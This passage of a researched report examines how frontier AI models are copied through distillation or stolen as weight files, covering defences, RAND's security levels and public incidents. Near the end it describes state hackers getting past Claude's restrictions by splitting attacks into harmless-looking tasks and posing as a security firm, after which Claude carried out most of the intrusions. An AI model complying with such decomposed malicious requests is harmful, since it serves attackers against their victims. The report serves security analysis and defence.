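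The reason seems to be that distillation widens the range of solutions a student will try. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the student never solves the problem. If distillation raises the student's chance of success on each attempt to just 2%, the student has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, and further training can build on that success. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation improved students' success over many attempts more than reinforcement learning did, though it helped less with the first attempt.

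The teacher's answers give a company with few chips a better starting model, but reinforcement learning takes more computing power than any other stage after the initial training. Anthropic argued in February that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, and used this to support US export controls on them, which it had long favoured.

Anthropic's own research found distillation more effective than most of these experiments did. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that distillation can considerably improve a student model's coding, reasoning and use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected. It also claimed that better reasoning carries over to subjects that barely appear in the exchanges, including biology and hacking. In 2023, Gudibande's team found almost no such spread. The two findings could both be right, since modern student models are much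 stronger and learn from written reasoning instead of chat. But Anthropic published no figures with its claims, and it is a party to the dispute.

### Whether the safeguards carry over

Anthropic wrote in February that models built by illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" the teacher's safeguards, and in September that the safeguards do not transfer. The White House memorandum of April 2026 went further, saying that distillation allows foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to the Washington Examiner. Evidence that safeguards are lost as a side effect does not prove that anyone removes them on purpose, or vice versa. Axios reports that the memorandum also raised concerns about guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which have more to do with political slant than with weapons or hacking.

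A distilled copy will almost inevitably lose some of the original model's safeguards. Developers protect a model partly by screening requests and answers with separate software and by closing the accounts of people who misuse it. These protections aren't part of the model, so a student can't learn them from its answers. A student could learn to refuse dangerous requests from examples of refusals, but a copyist who wants coding ability will collect few of these and will probably filter them out as useless. One who collects a broad sample of conversations, as Gudibande's team did, might copy some of the teacher's caution along with its style.

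The student may also refuse some requests because of its earlier training, and its developer can add or remove refusal training at any time. A researcher could measure the effect of distillation by giving the student the same dangerous requests before and after it learned from the teacher, and counting the refusals. Anthropic's statements don't include such a count, and the newer experiments described above tested mathematics and science. The claim is therefore plausible but poorly documented. Its importance also depends on how much ability the student gained, since a weak model without safeguards is less dangerous than a strong one.

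Refusals can also limit what a student model learns. Javaheri's team cites a case reported by Anthropic in which a rival developer tried to use Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's hacking skills. Fable's safeguards block cybersecurity questions, and the attempt reportedly failed.

### Making answers harder to copy

Developers' most common defence is to hide a model's reasoning or show customers only a summary. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google says its systems detected the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning.

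But summaries that help honest readers can also help someone copy the model. Javaheri's team trained small student models on reasoning reconstructed from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. After reinforcement learning, the students did about as well as others trained on the full reasoning, which the team had for the Claude and GPT models. The students had no more than three billion parameters, the tests covered only mathematics, and the team avoided the developers' most capable models. It is uncertain whether summaries reveal as much about long programming tasks, though the team expects that they do. Summaries still make copying more work, and they reportedly keep models from leaking passwords that appear in their hidden text.

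Another approach is to alter the answers so that they make poor training material. In antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, introduced, the developer uses a small model of its own as a stand-in for the unknown student. For each token v that the teacher might write next, it estimates how much a student's performance would suffer from training on that token, and changes the teacher's score accordingly:

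adjusted score(v) = original score(v) + λ · harm(v)

The developer sets λ, and at zero the teacher generates text normally. Raising λ makes the teacher more likely to select tokens that still fit the text but do more damage to the student's training.

Honest customers receive the same altered text. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters* shows antidistillation sampling producing malformed fragments and switching languages partway through an answer to an English question. Javaheri's team tested three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three left the student weaker after distillation. But after reinforcement learning, the students trained on the two milder versions had almost caught up with one trained on unaltered answers. The strongest version did lasting damage, mostly because it had made the teacher very bad. The team thinks developers could not accept even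 the 10% loss, since customers would move to a competitor.

Researchers have looked for gentler methods. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes changing only a few influential parts of the reasoning, so that it stays coherent. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, have a language model rewrite the reasoning before the customer sees it. They report a strong effect on students with no loss in the teacher's accuracy, and sometimes a gain. That would remove the main objection to altered answers. However, Javaheri's team says all the earlier work that it knew of measured students straight after distillation, so these defences may look stronger than they are. Researchers also have no common standard for comparing them. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, note that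 studies don't even share a way to specify how capable an attacker they assume.

Watermarks may help a developer prove that its model was copied, though they don't prevent copying. The developer hides a statistical pattern in its model's answers, a student model trained on those answers picks up the pattern, and the developer looks for it in the student's output. Ma and colleagues say they can detect their watermark reliably with essentially no false alarms. A copyist who suspects a watermark can have another model rephrase the answers before training on them, and Javaheri's team notes that rewording often breaks such patterns. A watermark in the teacher model's text would also do little against a rival who collects only grades from the teacher.

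All these defences apply to one answer at a time, but a single request seldom shows why the customer sent it. A mathematician who wants every step of a proof and a company collecting proofs as training data may send identical questions, so leaving out steps would hurt both. Javaheri's team therefore sees more promise in looking at many requests together, although spreading them over many accounts makes this difficult. The team believes that developers so far detect such patterns only after the fact, which seems inconsistent with Google's account of spotting an attack in real time.

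Anthropic already looks for coordinated activity across accounts and shares technical indicators with other developers. It has also tightened identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says people most often exploit to open fraudulent accounts. These checks also apply to legitimate students, researchers and founders.

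## Stealing the weight files

The defences against distillation do nothing against someone who has copied the weights. The thief can run the whole model for as long as they like, reading its full chain of thought and the probability of every token, and the developer cannot cut them off.

Retraining a stolen model takes little computing power compared with building one. Muennighoff's team fine-tuned its 32-billion-parameter student model in about seven H100-hours. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same training would take about 220 H100-hours for a trillion-parameter model, though it would need many chips at once to hold the model in memory. Besides removing the model's refusals, a thief could train it to specialise in one subject or use it to teach a smaller, cheaper model. The thief would have access to the teacher's full output probabilities and could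 query it without limit.

### Nine classes of attack

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts 38 attack methods into nine classes, drawing on published cases and interviews with 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies.

Four of the classes are familiar from other computer break-ins. Attackers run their own code on a company's machines, usually through a software flaw. They use stolen or guessed passwords, defeat the system that controls access, or get around the main defences, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. In a fifth class, they go through suppliers, whose products and staff may reach places that an outsider cannot. Human intelligence includes bribery, extortion and placing a recruit in the company. Physical access ranges from planting a small device to a military takeover of the building. Another class covers wiretaps,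 side channels and ways into networks with no internet connection. The last covers attacks specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. RAND also puts parameter recovery and distillation in this class, so its 38 methods include all three routes to a model.

RAND asked its specialists how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method. By the scores in its table, nine methods have at most a 20% chance for any attacker weaker than a state, and a better chance for at least some state operations. (RAND's text gives the number as eight.)

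| Method | Standard state operation | Top-priority operation by a leading state |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a recruit in the company | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Using leverage over the organisation | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Getting past physical access controls | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Armed break-in | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Side channels | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Breaking into protected hardware | 20–40% | 40–60% |
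| Parameter recovery | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Backdoors deliberately built into security products | 20–40% | 20–40% |
| Military takeover | up to 20% | 20–40% |

The methods at the top of the table depend more on access to people and buildings than on code. States have a smaller advantage in ordinary hacking. RAND's specialists gave criminal groups a better than 80% chance of succeeding with social engineering (tricking staff into helping) and a 60–80% chance of finding and using a previously unknown software flaw.

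RAND estimated these percentages for an average technology company with basic security, which a leading AI developer should exceed. It also counted an attack as successful if the attacker got closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. If a theft required three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, it would have a 34% chance overall, although a state can try again after a failure.

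The specialists disagreed more about state attackers than about criminals, and most thought the feasibility of the AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. The score for parameter recovery looks high compared with the published research.

### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND ranks attackers by the people, time and money behind an operation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker of the same rank. The last column gives a few of the measures RAND adds at each level.

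| Attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Some measures at the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Standard commercial security products, multifactor login |
| 2. Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers; outside security reviews |
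| 3. Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Few people with access; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence |
| 4. Standard state operation | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; four independent layers |
| 5. Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

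Insiders belong in the third row with crime syndicates, despite having far less money and expertise, because they already have access. The fourth and fifth rows can describe the same country. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 fourth-row operations a year, but only a handful of fifth-row ones. To decide which level of security it needs, a developer therefore has to guess how badly a foreign government wants its model.

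The specialists mostly agreed about the first two levels. They disagreed about the top level, where some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen employees at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it, had broad support, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not yet ready for everyday use.

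RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", but partly revised this in 2026. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for an SL5 facility that developers could build now with proven technology. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the critical components. But the facility would only run finished models, with fixed software, few outside connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for purposes such as national security and emergency response. A company that trains new models and serves millions of customers would still have most of its machines elsewhere.

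The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, who are drafting a plan for reaching SL5, the highest level on the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), whose first version came out in May, defines SL5 as a level that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations.

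For the middle of the scale, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a developer could introduce within six to 12 months. The controls are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. Because a state can use any method that criminals use, they would also make theft harder for a state, but RAND does not offer them as protection against states.

The ranking may be going out of date. Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, warns in his 2025 proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If he is right, ten people with $1 million can now do more than they could when RAND wrote its definitions.

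### Moving a terabyte

Once attackers reach the weights, they still have to get them out. The time this takes over a network is

t = 8 · N · b / r

where N is the number of weights, b the number of bytes that store each one, and r the speed of the connection in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills one terabyte. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. Storing each weight in two bytes would double both times.

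The model's legitimate output is tiny by comparison. At four characters per token, a 1,000-token answer takes up about four kilobytes, so the weight file is as large as 250 million such answers. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second for all its customers needs to send only 0.32 megabits per second. If the developer limits the server to that speed, a thief who used all of it would need 289 days to copy the file. Customers would get no answers during that time, so someone would notice.

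Developers limit outgoing traffic, or egress, to slow the theft of weight files. A limit can't prevent a break-in, but it gives the security team days or months to discover one. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences, but warns that compressing the weights can make theft considerably easier. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses such limits. The same paper suggests allowing a server to send a message only in reply to an incoming request.

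The limit on outgoing data has to apply close to the machines that hold the weights. A developer whose models wrote a trillion tokens a day would send out about four terabytes of text daily, so a cap on the whole company's traffic would leave room for a one-terabyte file. RAND's SL4 puts the limit into the hardware, where an attacker who has taken over the software cannot raise it. RAND's specialists argued heatedly about the idea. Some thought it extremely useful and harmless to normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. A server that sends only text needs little bandwidth, which supports the first group. But a model that produces video needs a much faster connection, and developers sometimes have to move the weights themselves, for example to a new data centre.

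Network limits do not stop someone from walking out with a drive, and a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. At SL5, RAND therefore calls for data-transfer rules strict enough that even people with approved access could not take large amounts of data out of the room.

### Running a stolen model

RAND names only two things a thief needs to use stolen weights: computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. It thinks the architecture is harder to protect than the weights because many more employees have to know it. It also thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights anyway. If the developer encrypted the file, the thief would also need the key.

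Running a stolen model for a small number of users takes modest computing power. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them would be just enough to hold a terabyte of weights, and a few more would provide working space. Based on 2024 prices, RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $5,000 per billion. The thief would not have to pay for training, which RAND says cost $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

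An intelligence service that wanted the model for a few hundred analysts could run it on a small cluster. A company that wanted to sell it to millions of people would need thousands of chips, so a shortage of advanced chips would hinder the company much more than the intelligence service. The company would also have trouble explaining where its new model came from.

A thief would also need serving software and engineers, which aren't on RAND's list. Free software for running open models is widely available, and engineers who work with those models could probably adapt it to a stolen one. This would take longer if the stolen model had an unusual architecture or was designed for chips the thief doesn't own. A state with its own AI industry has people who can do this work, but a criminal group may not and might have to look for a buyer.

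A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, though nobody has measured how fast. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival could train an equally good model after two years with roughly an eighth of the computing power. If the original training used $100 million worth, the stolen file would then save the thief only about $12.5 million. The estimate stops at 2023, so the present rate may be quite different.

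A stolen model loses its value faster for some uses than for others. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is most useful to an attacker until defenders have something equally good, which may take only months. A model that can help with a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after a better chatbot comes out. A company that wants to stay competitive would have to steal each new model or learn to make its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a developer might reasonably protect its weights to level 4 and its know-how only to level 2. The know-how would then be the easier target.

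### What developers claim, and what outsiders can check

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security and deployment measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 belongs to Anthropic's own scale, which is separate from RAND's. The policy then in force required Anthropic to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" who tried to steal its weights. The company did not claim to be safe from a determined state.

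Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Earlier versions rested on what the company calls if-then commitments, which required stricter protection, including against weight theft, if a model reached a certain level of ability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, says Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not provide that protection in time. Anthropic now argues that some of these commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since a developer that held back alone might fall behind less careful ones. GovAI gives one of RAND's security levels as an example of such a commitment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy keeps the existing protections, requires security against insiders, and names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the industry.

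Anthropic commits to stopping criminals and insiders, and thinks the whole industry should be able to stop a standard state operation. Its argument about competition is reasonable up to a point, but it also lets the company avoid an expensive promise. Anthropic explained the change by pointing to RAND's 2024 verdict on SL5, which RAND still held at the time but which did not apply to SL4.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that developers harden every system that handles the weights, from training to everyday use, let other programs reach the model only through a narrow interface, and monitor that interface for attempts to copy the model. These recommendations are not evidence of how well Google's own systems would hold up against an intelligence service.

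In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher from the SL5 task force says that developers' current security levels are not public and that she can only estimate them. She also says that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expects developers to move them into data centres. RAND rules out local copies from SL2 upwards, so a developer with weights on laptops would not meet SL2, which is meant to stop attackers with $10,000 to spend.

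Developers have good reason to say little about their defences, since a detailed account would help an attacker. An independent inspector could examine the defences without publishing them. Anthropic took a step towards this in April 2026, when it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But reviewing a report is less demanding than trying to break into the network, and only an attempted break-in would test whether the weights are safe.

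An inspector would also need an agreed standard. RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends a standard that starts with current best practice and later covers defence against sophisticated state attackers, so that companies could prove their security to customers and insurers. The US government has begun work on one. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that NIST has released a draft analysis of threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, with basic recommendations for closing those gaps.

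## State hackers and insiders at AI companies: the public record

Outsiders can't test a developer's defences, so the evidence here comes from attacks that have become public. Since 2022, hackers and insiders have taken technical documents, staff discussions, access keys and research from AI companies and from organisations that use AI. Criminals have also stolen some organisations' own models, but no known case involves the weights of a leading developer's model. The accounts come from victims, security companies, anonymous sources and one criminal trial, so some are much stronger evidence than others.

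### Two incidents at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. They said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government and did not inform the FBI.

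The hacker therefore took know-how but not weights. No outside investigator is known to have tested the executives' belief about who was responsible, so the case is weak evidence for or against state involvement. It shows that an intruder could reach design information that a state would want.

An attempt in 2024 had clearer links to China. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reported that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user and sent customer-support e-mails to OpenAI's staff. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to make someone open a file or reveal a password. The attachments carried malware that could have taken screenshots and copied data from an employee's computer. OpenAI contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and concluded that its security controls had stopped the messages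 before they reached company accounts, which leaves open whether any reached personal accounts. The label "China-based" describes the group's location and does not establish whether the Chinese government was involved.

Proofpoint, an American e-mail security company, had described a very similar campaign in May 2024. Someone sent malware called SugarGh0st to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected with a single leading American AI organisation. The sender claimed to have had problems with an AI tool and asked for help with the questions in an attached file. SugarGh0st, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer, is a variant of Gh0st RAT, an older program that Chinese-speaking hackers have often used. Gh0st RAT's code has long been public, so the use of a variant is only weak evidence of who the attacker was. Proofpoint did not attribute the campaign to a government, but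 inferred from the choice of recipients that the sender probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI.

Proofpoint's provisional name for the sender also contained "SweetSpecter". The two companies were probably describing the same operation, since the name and year match and the ruse is nearly identical. Counting it twice exaggerates the record. Neither company reported that the hackers obtained anything. If the hackers had succeeded, they would have controlled some staff computers. This could have given them passwords and documents, but they would usually have needed to do more to get the model weights.

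### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre secrets

The best-documented theft is Linwei Ding's, because prosecutors had to prove it in court. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded them to his own computer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and at trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

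The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run its models. They covered Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and its systems built on GPUs, the graphics chips most other developers use. They also covered the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and SmartNIC, a network component Google designed for these machines. Accounts of the case do not mention model weights, so Ding took know-how rather than a model.

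Ding was pursuing business in China at the time. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Rongshu, a young technology company, offered him the post of chief technology officer several months after the uploads began. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large AI models. In one document, Zhisuan cited experience with Google's platform and said that the company needed only to "replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that Ding told Google about neither company, and that he had an intern use his ID card to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China.

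In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

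Ding finished the uploads months before his most direct known link to the Chinese state, an application in late 2023 to a government-backed programme for attracting technology talent. The Zhisuan document, which also proposed a platform suited to China's "national conditions", dates from November of that year.

The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, and to two years of supervised release. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. In October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI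 trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department chose them from his business network while he was appealing his conviction. The sanctions don't restore the espionage finding, because a government can impose them without persuading a jury.

On the surviving evidence, Ding was an insider who stole for his own business. The judge found that prosecutors had failed to prove what Ding knew or intended, but did not rule out that China's government benefited from the theft. Because the espionage verdict no longer stands, the case is not a proven instance of state espionage.

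### Google's finding about state hackers

The most reassuring evidence about hacking groups is Google Threat Intelligence Group's statement that it observed no direct attacks on frontier models by the APT groups it tracked during 2025. The statement does not cover indirect attacks, other models, groups Google did not track, or other years, and Google may have missed some attacks.

Google sees attacks on its own products and learns of others through research and through Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins for clients. A competitor that hired another firm to investigate an intrusion might never tell Google. The word "tracked" excludes intruders whom Google's analysts have not yet linked to a known group. Google does not define "direct attacks". Breaking into a server that holds weights would surely count, but an e-mail to a researcher or an intrusion at a supplier might not.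 The statement would not cover the SweetSpecter attempt in any case, because the attempt took place in 2024.

The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) describes a little-known group, called UNC6508 by Google, that secretly stole data in the United States and Canada for more than a year. Between 2023 and 2025 it looked for information on defence intelligence and military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, among other subjects. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google said in September 2026 that the group also specifically targets proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military research institutions. Google could therefore be right that no tracked group attacked a frontier model in 2025, even though a China-linked group was seeking AI research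 elsewhere during the same period.

Sources also differ in how firmly they link this group to the Chinese state. Infosecurity Magazine calls it a Chinese nation-state actor, and The Straits Times calls it Chinese-linked. Google, as quoted by Gizmodo, is more cautious and describes activity "aligned with the strategic interests" of China. That is a judgement about who benefits, and it could also fit a contractor or a patriotic volunteer.

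In its May 2026 update, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that frontier models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise", and that attackers had not found a breakthrough way past the models' core security logic. This finding is about how well the models resist attack, whereas the February one was about whether state groups had attacked them. The reference to security logic also suggests that Google was thinking at least partly of people manipulating a running model, which has little to do with copying its files.

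The edition that Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 8 September goes further. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it reported that state espionage groups and criminal extortionists increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026. The targets extended "beyond AI labs and frontier AI companies" to government, military and healthcare organisations. This implies that AI developers were targeted too, but the magazine's account names no developer and describes no state theft of a frontier model. The September edition still marks a change from February, when Google's main concern about copying was distillation. The next edition, in November, opened with attackers' use of autonomous AI systems rather than the theft of AI.

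### What CrowdStrike counted

CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, made a much stronger claim in June. It announced its report on threats to technology companies under the headline "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". The main figure was that groups linked to China carried out more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions into the technology sector between April 2025 and March 2026. CrowdStrike named five of them: Murky Panda, Mustang Panda, Overcast Panda, Sunrise Panda and Warp Panda. ("Panda" is its label for groups linked to China, and "Chollima" for those linked to North Korea.)

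The figure counts intrusions into technology companies of all kinds, which the trade publication TechInformed lists as computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software. AI developers are a small part of that sector, and the figure does not show how many intrusions involved them.

Neither CrowdStrike's summary of the report nor the press release describes anyone taking an AI model. The summary says Sunrise Panda targeted the mail systems of technology companies in East and Southeast Asia, which may give access to government communications. Murky Panda tried common passwords against accounts at more than 340 mostly American organisations in several industries. Warp Panda exploited software flaws at North American technology companies and kept its access to their networks.

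CrowdStrike infers the link to AI from China's goals and the choice of targets. In the summary, it writes cautiously that the operations appear "to be driven by" an interest in technology and intellectual property, and that AI is "likely" a valuable target. That is plausible, since China's government openly wants to be self-sufficient in advanced technology. But CrowdStrike also notes that the same groups use technology companies to reach those companies' customers, and a spy who breaks into an e-mail provider to read a ministry's messages doesn't need the provider's AI research. In the much less cautious press release, Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, said that AI capabilities "are the prize". Selling protection against these attacks gives CrowdStrike a reason to describe them dramatically, but also access to evidence that few others have. China's embassy in Washington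 told Reuters that China opposes hacking, and rejected what it called smears.

TechInformed gives the full breakdown as China 58.5%, North Korea 22%, Iran 14.6% and Russia 4.9%. These percentages are hard to interpret because neither CrowdStrike's press release nor its summary gives the number of intrusions behind them. The smallest total that would produce all four is 41, with 24 intrusions linked to China, but larger totals would also fit.

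CrowdStrike also left one North Korean group, Famous Chollima, out of the breakdown because its many operations would have distorted the figures. The group accounted for 47% of state-sponsored intrusions into technology companies in which a person was working at the keyboard. If both statistics count the same kind of intrusion, which is uncertain, including the group would reduce China's share to about 31% (53% of 58.5%) and raise North Korea's to about 59%, putting North Korea first. Leaving the group out is defensible in a study of espionage, since it mostly wants money.

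Famous Chollima's members use false identities, AI-generated personas and US front companies to get remote jobs at technology companies, and their earnings go to the North Korean government. The US Justice Department said in June 2025 that North Korean workers had obtained such jobs at more than 100 American companies. The FBI had warned in January 2025 that some used their access to copy proprietary data. RAND's specialists rated placing a recruit in a company among the methods where states had the greatest advantage, and North Korea has shown that a state can do this on a large scale, even at companies that check whom they hire. A worker who wanted model weights would still need a job with access to them, and neither CrowdStrike nor the US agencies, as TechInformed cites them, report that any of these workers took a model.

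### Attacks on suppliers, and models held for ransom

A hacker can also reach AI companies through the software they use. Programmers build on packages of free code that other people maintain, so an attacker who alters a popular package can infect everyone who installs the new version. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack. In 2026, criminals carried out most of the reported attacks of this kind that affected AI.

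In March, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the criminal group TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with several software projects, including LiteLLM, a tool that connects a company's programs to models from several developers. TeamPCP added malware that collected passwords and access keys from systems used to build software, and made money from them by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. Google warned that the attack could also expose many keys to AI accounts, because LiteLLM handles those keys for its users.

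A proxy reseller can use a stolen API key, but the key gives no access to the model's weights. Infosecurity Magazine reports that TeamPCP, which Google calls UNC6780, sells credentials for AI tools to other criminal groups. A state could buy them too, though neither account mentions one doing so. Credential theft could do more damage at an AI developer, where the stolen passwords might belong to someone who works with the weights.

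Extortionists have taken AI models. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese account of Google's September findings, describes two unnamed victims. This section covers both cases below, along with the supplier attacks and the espionage by UNC6508.

| Attacker | Type | Target | What the attacker did or took |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeamPCP | Criminal | LiteLLM and other software projects | Passwords and access keys |
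| Unnamed group | Criminal | A healthcare organisation | Company data, drug research, AI research data and the organisation's own AI models |
| Unnamed group | Criminal | A company that generates media with AI | Source code, prompts, model scripts and confidential credentials |
| Stardust Chollima | North Korean state | Axios, a software package with 100 million downloads a week | Tampered with the package, probably exposing millions of users |
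| Operators of the Glassworm malware | Unknown | 350 code repositories on GitHub | Inserted malicious code |
| UNC6508 | Linked to the Chinese state | North American research institutions | Stole data, with AI research among its targets |

The Axios package is a general tool for web programming, unrelated to the news outlet of the same name. The table includes the North Korean attack on it because AI companies, like everyone else, use such packages. No one has shown that the attack was aimed at AI companies.

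The healthcare case is the closest of these to weight theft. ITmedia does not specify whether the thieves obtained the weight files, but a stolen model would be of little use without them. The model was probably far smaller than a frontier model and less well protected, so its theft is weak evidence about security at the leading developers. The thieves also had a different motive, since they threatened to publish what they had taken unless the victim paid. That threat works whether or not they can run the model.

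The table's division between states and criminals depends on attribution, which AI is making harder. Analysts sometimes infer a state's involvement from the skill and scale of an attack, but *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) indicates that AI now lets weaker attackers work at a similar level. For example, Infosecurity Magazine describes a criminal group that used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a campaign of mass password theft in less than six hours after breaking into a company's cloud systems. A few years ago, an operation that fast might have suggested a well-staffed intelligence service.

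### A state using a model it had not taken

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes Chinese state hackers using an American AI model for espionage, not stealing the model itself.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state, but its announcement does not give the evidence.

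The human operators chose the targets and built a system that used Claude to carry out the intrusions. They got past Claude's restrictions by dividing the work into small tasks that looked harmless and by telling Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm. Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, and collected passwords and private data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

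The case is good evidence that a state found Claude useful, but weak evidence that it tried to acquire the model. The group stole data from its victims but took nothing from Anthropic except the use of Claude through accounts. Anthropic could therefore examine the group's requests and close the accounts, which it did over the following ten days. In its announcement, Anthropic did not report that the group had collected Claude's answers to train another model.

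Google has found the same kind of use on a wider scale. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that used Gemini to research targets, write convincing phishing messages and fix their code. In May, Google added that UNC5673, a group linked to China, had used software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. As with resellers' traffic, pooled accounts alone don't show distillation, and UNC5673 usually targets governments in South and Southeast Asia.

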